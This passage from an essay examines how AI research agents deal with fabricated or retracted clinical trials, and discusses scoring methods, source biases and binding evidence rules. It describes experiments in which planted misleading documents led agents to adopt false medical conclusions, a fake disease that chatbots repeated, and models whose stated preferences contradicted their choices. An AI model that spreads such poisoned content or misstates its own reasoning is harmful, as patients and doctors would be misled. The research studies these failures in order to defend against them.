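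The models could identify the planted documents as false when that was their only task. Before the test, five models with search tools checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five flagged as misleading. Three of these models also powered the agents that the documents later misled. This selection probably made the test easier than real life, because it removed any document that one of the five had failed to flag.

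Telling agents to verify important claims helped only partly. With no defence, DeerFlow adopted 60% to 76% of the false conclusions, depending on the model. With the instruction, it adopted 37% to 57%. When a second agent checked the finished report, the range was 20% to 58%, and with both defences it was 15% to 62%. The second agent searched the same contaminated sources, so it could find the false document again and accept it. A lookup in an independent database doesn't have this weakness.

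Google's Gemini Deep Research also failed, in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The researchers had to supply the documents as local files, which may have made them seem more trustworthy than ordinary search results.

In a similar experiment on the open web, reported by Smithsonian Magazine, a researcher named Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease called bixonimania and described it in two fake preprints. Chatbots began to present the disease as real. The preprint server has since removed both preprints. Anyone testing a medical agent should keep the false papers in a closed collection, as the *Deep Research* team did, so that patients and other AI systems don't find them.

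### Scoring the conclusion

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a retraction-aware score for AI systems that do science:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

The denominator is at least 1. A higher score is better, and software can calculate it from the Retraction Watch and Crossref data once someone has sorted the citations.

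Suppose an answer about the vitamin tablet has 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted trials. It scores 1 − 2/40, or 0.95. If the other 38 citations support background facts, such as how common chest infections are, the retracted trials may be the only evidence that the tablet works. The score would be the same if the retracted trials were minor ones among many and removing them didn't change the conclusion. Adding 40 more background citations would raise the score to 0.975, and an answer with no citations would score a perfect 1.

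Chauhan calls the score imperfect and expects systems that cite widely to score about 0.998 in many cases, because retractions are rare. The score is more informative on subjects with many retractions. Chauhan cites a study in which three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers, a problem this score would have revealed. But an answer based entirely on Elgazzar's trial would have scored 1 until that trial was withdrawn.

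A better test would measure how much the bad trials change the conclusion. The tester gives the agent the same question and the same collection of papers twice, once with the bad trial and once without it, then compares the answers. For a relative risk, the change is:

shift = |ln(relative risk with the bad trial) − ln(relative risk without it)|

In the earlier example of four honest trials and one fake, an agent that accepts the fake reports 0.75 instead of 1.00, a shift of 0.29 on the natural log scale, while an agent that rejects it still reports 1.00. The certainty ratings with and without the fake should be compared separately, because a fabricated trial can raise the rating while barely moving the estimate.

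The test also needs controls. Agents can give different answers to the same question, so the tester should repeat each run several times. Removing a sound trial of similar size would show how much the answer changes just from having less data, a comparison that VITALITY lacked. The collection should also include honest trials with late registrations or badly written reports, so that an agent can't pass the test by rejecting every trial.

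If models grade the answers, they need specific criteria. Jeong found that a checklist written for each question before grading raised the correlation between judge models' scores from 0.35 to 0.82. For the ivermectin question, one criterion could be that the answer must not present ivermectin's benefit as established.

The contaminated reviews in VITALITY could supply real test cases. If the search covers only papers and notices from before a trial's retraction, the agent can pass only by screening the trial itself, but if later notices are included, it can pass by looking up the retraction. Models may have learned about famous retractions in training, so the test should favour obscure trials and include some newly invented ones.

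## Should the standards bind agents as fixed rules?

A developer who builds these checks into an agent has to decide what happens when the model's assessment conflicts with one of them. The checks can be advisory, or they can be binding, in which case ordinary software keeps any trial that fails a check out of the main result, whatever the model's assessment.

### The argument for binding rules

The argument has four premises:

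1. Agents favour some sources over others even when nobody has told them how to.
2. Nobody can audit a weighting that isn't written down.
3. People can audit a written standard.
4. An agent repeats its mistakes to a great many users.

If all four are true, developers should replace the model's unwritten preferences with written rules that it can't override.

There is good evidence that language models prefer some sources over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of news stories or research papers with the same meaning but different source labels. Several models, mostly the larger ones, consistently preferred certain sources. Some of these preferences were sensible, as when the models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. But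 when the researchers swapped the labels on real news articles, the models' choices shifted with the labels.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 models on conflicting facts about invented people and places, so the models could not already know the answers. Most favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference. This matters for medical questions because one fabricated trial may be repeated in a preprint, several reviews and a news report. But neither team asked models to weigh clinical trials, and the models were small or are now old.

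Researchers can audit an unwritten weighting by changing the labels, as both teams did. Asking the model is less reliable. Schuster and colleagues found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it acted on. But experiments like these reveal only average tendencies, so a doctor can't use them to find out why a particular answer relied on one trial and ignored another.

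In *DeepER-Med*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) complain that most research agents lack explicit criteria that users can inspect. Their own agent screens evidence by predefined criteria for relevance, strength and methodological quality. Experts rated 77 of its 100 answers highly accurate, compared with 69 for the best commercial system. The systems also used different models and search methods, so the criteria may not explain the difference.

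Written rules are easier to audit because their faults are visible. Gumus tested the scoring rules for EvidenceAgentBench by giving the judge model an empty answer. For 14 of 30 questions, the judge treated the empty answer as a refusal, so he reworded the rule. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026) describes an agent for brain-imaging research and includes the prompt it uses to grade evidence. Under this prompt, the agent rates inconsistency and publication bias from the text of a single study. Nobody can judge either from one study, because both are properties of a set of studies. Anyone who knows GRADE can spot this mistake by reading the prompt.

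Writing a standard down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, telling models not to favour any news outlet hardly changed their choices, and sometimes made the preference stronger. A more specific instruction, to prioritise price when choosing an Amazon seller, worked better: GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. But the model still passed over the cheapest offer 30% of the time, so a rule is binding only if ordinary code enforces it. Code can drop a retracted paper, but a rule about implausible recruitment would still depend on the model's judgement.

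The premise about repeated mistakes is also largely right, and asking a second agent may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model. By the usual formula, ten such agents are worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters:

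10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4

Some of this agreement may arise because certain questions are hard for every model, a complication that *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) discusses.

Agents that follow the same rules can also make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a common scoring rule can do more harm overall than noisier, independent judgements. For example, if every agent excluded trials that weren't registered in advance, they would all miss the same sound trials from before registries existed. If the rule is written down, however, developers can find the mistake, correct it and work out which answers it affected.

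The premises therefore support written criteria that code enforces where possible and that developers can revise. They don't establish that a failed check should always exclude a study.

### Questions that no trial has answered

RoB 2 and INSPECT-SR apply only to randomised trials, and most questions in science, policy and AI research have none. Even medicine relies on many treatments that have never been tested in one. *Evidence in Medicine and Evidence-Based Medicine* (Worrall, 2007) gives the examples of penicillin for pneumonia and surgery for appendicitis. Nobody would now assign patients with acute appendicitis to placebo surgery. A well-known textbook of evidence-based medicine advised readers to stop reading a study if it wasn't randomised, although the movement's leaders have also taken a softer line. An agent that strictly followed the textbook's advice would report that there is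 no evidence for appendicitis surgery.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues in *Are RCTs the gold standard?* that no method is universally best. She distinguishes methods that "clinch" a conclusion from those that only "vouch" for it. An ideal trial clinches its conclusion. If the two groups have the same mix of every other cause, and more people recover in the treated group, the treatment must have helped at least some of them. But this proof covers only the people in the trial. The treatment could still harm a subgroup, and a population with more people from that subgroup could do worse on it. Applying the result elsewhere requires further assumptions, and the evidence for them usually comes from methods that rank below trials in a hierarchy of evidence.

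Cartwright gives an example of good vouching evidence. Poor people tend to have worse health. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot attributes this to the stress of low status, while the economist Angus Deaton argues that ill health costs people their jobs and income. If Deaton is right, the link between income and death should be weaker among retired people, whose health no longer affects their earnings, and among women, who were less attached to the labour force when the data were collected. Both predictions were correct. Reviewers using GRADE would start this evidence at low certainty, and none of the three usual reasons for raising a rating covers a theory that makes successful predictions its rivals would not.

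Some criticisms of randomisation have good replies. Worrall argues that if indefinitely many factors could affect the outcome, at least one may well differ between the groups by chance. Senn (2012), in *Randomization, ratios and rationality*, answers that these factors matter only through their effect on the outcome. Anything that makes the groups differ will usually make patients within each group differ too, which widens the confidence interval. In Senn's example, 30,000 genes could influence how well 300 asthma patients breathe, and random assignment would still produce a valid interval for a drug's effect.

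Reasoning from mechanisms can also go badly wrong. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs such as flecainide to suppress irregular beats associated with later cardiac arrest. This made sense, but a randomised trial found more deaths from cardiac arrest among the treated patients, as Worrall recounts.

Someone can defend randomised trials without supporting a fixed ranking of evidence. Senn defends trials again in *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness* (2020), but writes that he loathes "pyramids of evidence". *The epistemic status of randomized trials versus observational studies*, from the University of Oxford, reports that researchers have had difficulty finding an average difference between the results of the two kinds of study. However, large errors in opposite directions could cancel out and leave an average close to zero.

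These criticisms are strong against a rule that ranks studies by design, but they have little force against rules that require checking whether a study has been retracted, whether its numbers are possible, or whether it took place. Cartwright's reasoning supports such checks, because a deductive argument is only as secure as its weakest premise, and every trial result depends on the premise that somebody carried out the trial. If there is only a 50% chance that somebody did, no design can make the result secure.

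### Arbitrary rules, evasion and false confidence

Reviewers often disagree when they apply the same tool, so a binding rule may make one team's interpretation permanent. The choice of checks is also open to dispute. Alfirevic and Weeks (2024) found 284 questions in 41 publications and condensed them to 77 in *Trustworthiness assessment of published clinical trials*. INSPECT-SR has 21 checks, and a group of obstetrics and gynaecology editors agreed on 21 criteria of their own. Their *Trustworthiness Criteria for Meta‐Analyses of Randomized Controlled Studies* comes close to a fixed rule, because a trial that fails an "absolute" criterion should normally stay out of the main results.

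Small differences in how judges interpret a rule can change the results. Two judge models agreed on 94% of decisions in the main test of EvidenceAgentBench, but Gumus found that their disagreements over one rule, a penalty for citing irrelevant sources, changed the ranking of the agents.

Even a somewhat arbitrary rule has an advantage over judging each case separately, because without a rule, a model biased towards a treatment could excuse late registration in a favourable trial and penalise it in an unfavourable one. Developers can also have the agent answer the same question under two reasonable readings of a rule. If the answer changes, the agent should tell the user.

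Fabricators can use public rules to learn what to avoid. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that detection and evasion will develop together, so any single layer of checks will become less effective. Language models already make it easier to invent data that pass statistical tests.

Keeping the rules secret would be a poor defence, however. Honest researchers couldn't follow rules they hadn't seen or challenge decisions based on them. A fabricator could also discover an agent's preferences by experiment, much as Khan and colleagues did. A better defence is to include checks against records that the trial's authors don't control. A fabricator can quickly invent a plausible recruitment rate, but has to register a trial in advance to get an early date in a public registry.

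Readers may also trust a completed checklist more than they should. The prompt in *Brain AI Scientist* allows only "low", "moderate" or "high" for inconsistency, so the model has to give a rating it has no basis for, and the result looks like a proper GRADE assessment. Adding a "not assessed" option would help, as would stating plainly what each check can't detect. Researchers could test this by giving doctors an agent's report with a planted error, attaching a completed checklist to half the copies, and seeing whether the doctors who got the checklist were less likely to notice the error.

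### Excluding a trial or giving it a probability

A binding rule usually either includes a trial or excludes it, but doubts about a trial come in degrees. An alternative is to estimate the probability that the trial is genuine, called q here, and give it influence in proportion. In the earlier example, four honest trials gave a relative risk of 1.0, and adding the doubtful trial changed this to 0.75. Excluding the trial treats q as 0, while accepting it without question treats q as 1. For values in between, the average on the log scale is:

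ln(combined relative risk) = q × ln(0.75) + (1 − q) × ln(1.0)

If q is 0.5, this gives −0.144, which converts back to a relative risk of about 0.87.

This average combines two very different cases. The best estimate is 0.75 if the trial is genuine and 1.0 if it is fake, and values near 0.87 are less probable than values near either estimate. A doctor might recommend the tablet only if it prevented at least a tenth of infections. The average meets that standard, but there is an even chance that the genuine evidence shows no benefit.

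It is more useful to report both results, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend for trials with "some concerns", along with the value of q at which the decision would change. Here the average reaches 0.9 when q is about 37%. The doctor then only has to judge whether the trial has more than a 37% chance of being genuine.

*Mixture priors for replication studies* (2024) recommends a similar "tipping-point analysis" for combining an original study with a replication. Its method discounts the original study using a weight that researchers can either fix or treat as uncertain.

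Discounting a trial that may have been fabricated is different from correcting an honest trial for bias. The University of Bristol's *Investigating and dealing with bias* outlines a Bayesian framework for including potentially biased studies in a meta-analysis. That approach makes sense when a distorted result still contains information about the real effect, which an invented result does not.

### Why the result itself should change q

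A genuine trial would rarely find a relative risk of 0.40 when four others find 1.0, whereas a fabricator might well report it. Bayes' rule shows how the result should change q:

revised q = (q × g) ÷ (q × g + (1 − q) × f)

Here g is the probability that a genuine trial would report this result, and f is the probability that a fabricated trial would.

Both have to be estimated. In this illustration, fabricators choose a relative risk between 0.3 and 1.0, with equal probability along the log scale. The value of g depends on how much the tablet's true effect varies between trials. The table starts with q at 50%. Its last column covers the case where the true relative risk is between 0.74 and 1.35 times the typical one in about two-thirds of trials.

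| Relative risk in the doubtful trial | Revised q if the true effect is always the same | Revised q if the true effect varies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Less than 0.001% | 7% |
| 0.80 | 55% | 52% |

A q of 50% therefore overstated the credibility of the trial that reported 0.40. But a fabricated trial that reports 0.80 becomes slightly more credible, so the calculation detects crude fakes better than careful ones. It can also count against a genuine trial, which would look like the outlier if one author had fabricated most of the trials on the question.

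Reviewers who dislike a result may also look harder for reasons to distrust it. Weeks and colleagues suggest that if a trial passes every other check, reviewers should presume it is legitimate and investigate the unusual result through risk-of-bias and GRADE assessments. An agent could reduce this bias by estimating q before reading the results, then revising the estimate with a formula chosen in advance.

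### Where q could come from

Base rates are one possible starting point, but they vary widely with what people count. Mol and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2% of researchers have been involved in misconduct. Carlisle classed 8% of all trials submitted to his journal, and 26% of those with participant data, as "zombies".

*Cochrane: the unfinished symphony of research synthesis* cites an interview study of Chinese authors, which found that only 7% of their supposed randomised trials were authentic. The other 93% were not necessarily fabricated, because a trial can also fail that test if its authors misunderstood randomisation. Applying such a figure to every trial from a country would also penalise honest researchers for where they work.

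Richard Smith, a former editor of The BMJ, suggested a much more sceptical starting point in a 2021 BMJ blog post, writing that it may be time to assume research is fraudulent until there is some evidence that it happened. One of his examples was a review that found the drug mannitol halved deaths from head injury. Cochrane's reviewers rewrote it after an investigation couldn't confirm that three of the trials had taken place. But an agent that started with q near zero for every trial could answer very few questions, because published papers rarely include the proof it would need.

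Detailed investigations would provide a better estimate. If investigators examined participant data from 100 trials with late registration and implausible recruitment and found false data in 30, an agent could start with a q of 70% for similar trials. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity* proposes training software on known problematic trials to produce risk scores, but those scores would depend on which trials investigators had chosen to examine.

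An author's record is relevant too. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* identified 81 Cochrane reviews that included at least one paper by a researcher with multiple retractions. If a review contains two trials by such a researcher, evidence that one is fake should lower the agent's probability, q, that the other is genuine.

For now, q is mostly a guess, and a figure such as 63% would be more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. Exclusion avoids stating a number, but it has the same effect as setting q to zero.

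### Fields without trial registries

Some checks work in almost any field. The Retraction Watch Database covers all subjects, and GRIM was first used on psychology papers. Other tools assess risk of bias in particular kinds of study. Assessors use ROBINS-I for non-randomised studies of treatments, comparing each study with the randomised trial that researchers would ideally have run. SYRCLE's tool for animal experiments includes a question about whether researchers placed the cages at random, since conditions can differ across a room. Neither tool is designed to check whether a study took place.

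Advance registration is harder to replace. Some psychologists now publish dated plans before collecting data, but most older studies have none, so a rule that excluded unregistered studies would remove much of the literature.

In psychology and laboratory biology, results from real experiments that don't replicate are probably a bigger problem than fabricated ones. Chauhan describes this with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. In one large project, about 36% of 100 psychology studies replicated, so if the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful, the gap is 56 percentage points. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 60 points for drug discovery and 35 for cancer biology, and these estimates may not apply to other fields.

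An agent working in these fields should therefore look for replications as well as retractions. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. An agent that found only the early studies would see consistent support for the theory, but a large replication by many laboratories found little support for it. A check for retractions would not reveal this. Even if q were 100%, meaning that the early studies were genuine, the theory could still be wrong.

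Registries are rare in AI research, but readers can sometimes check a result by running the published code. GRADE may be less useful in this field, since every comparison in the machine-learning review mentioned earlier was rated low or very low certainty. If researchers publish neither their code nor their model, an agent is in much the same position as a medical reviewer without participant data. Even when the code reproduces the published result, the researchers may have left out other runs that went badly.
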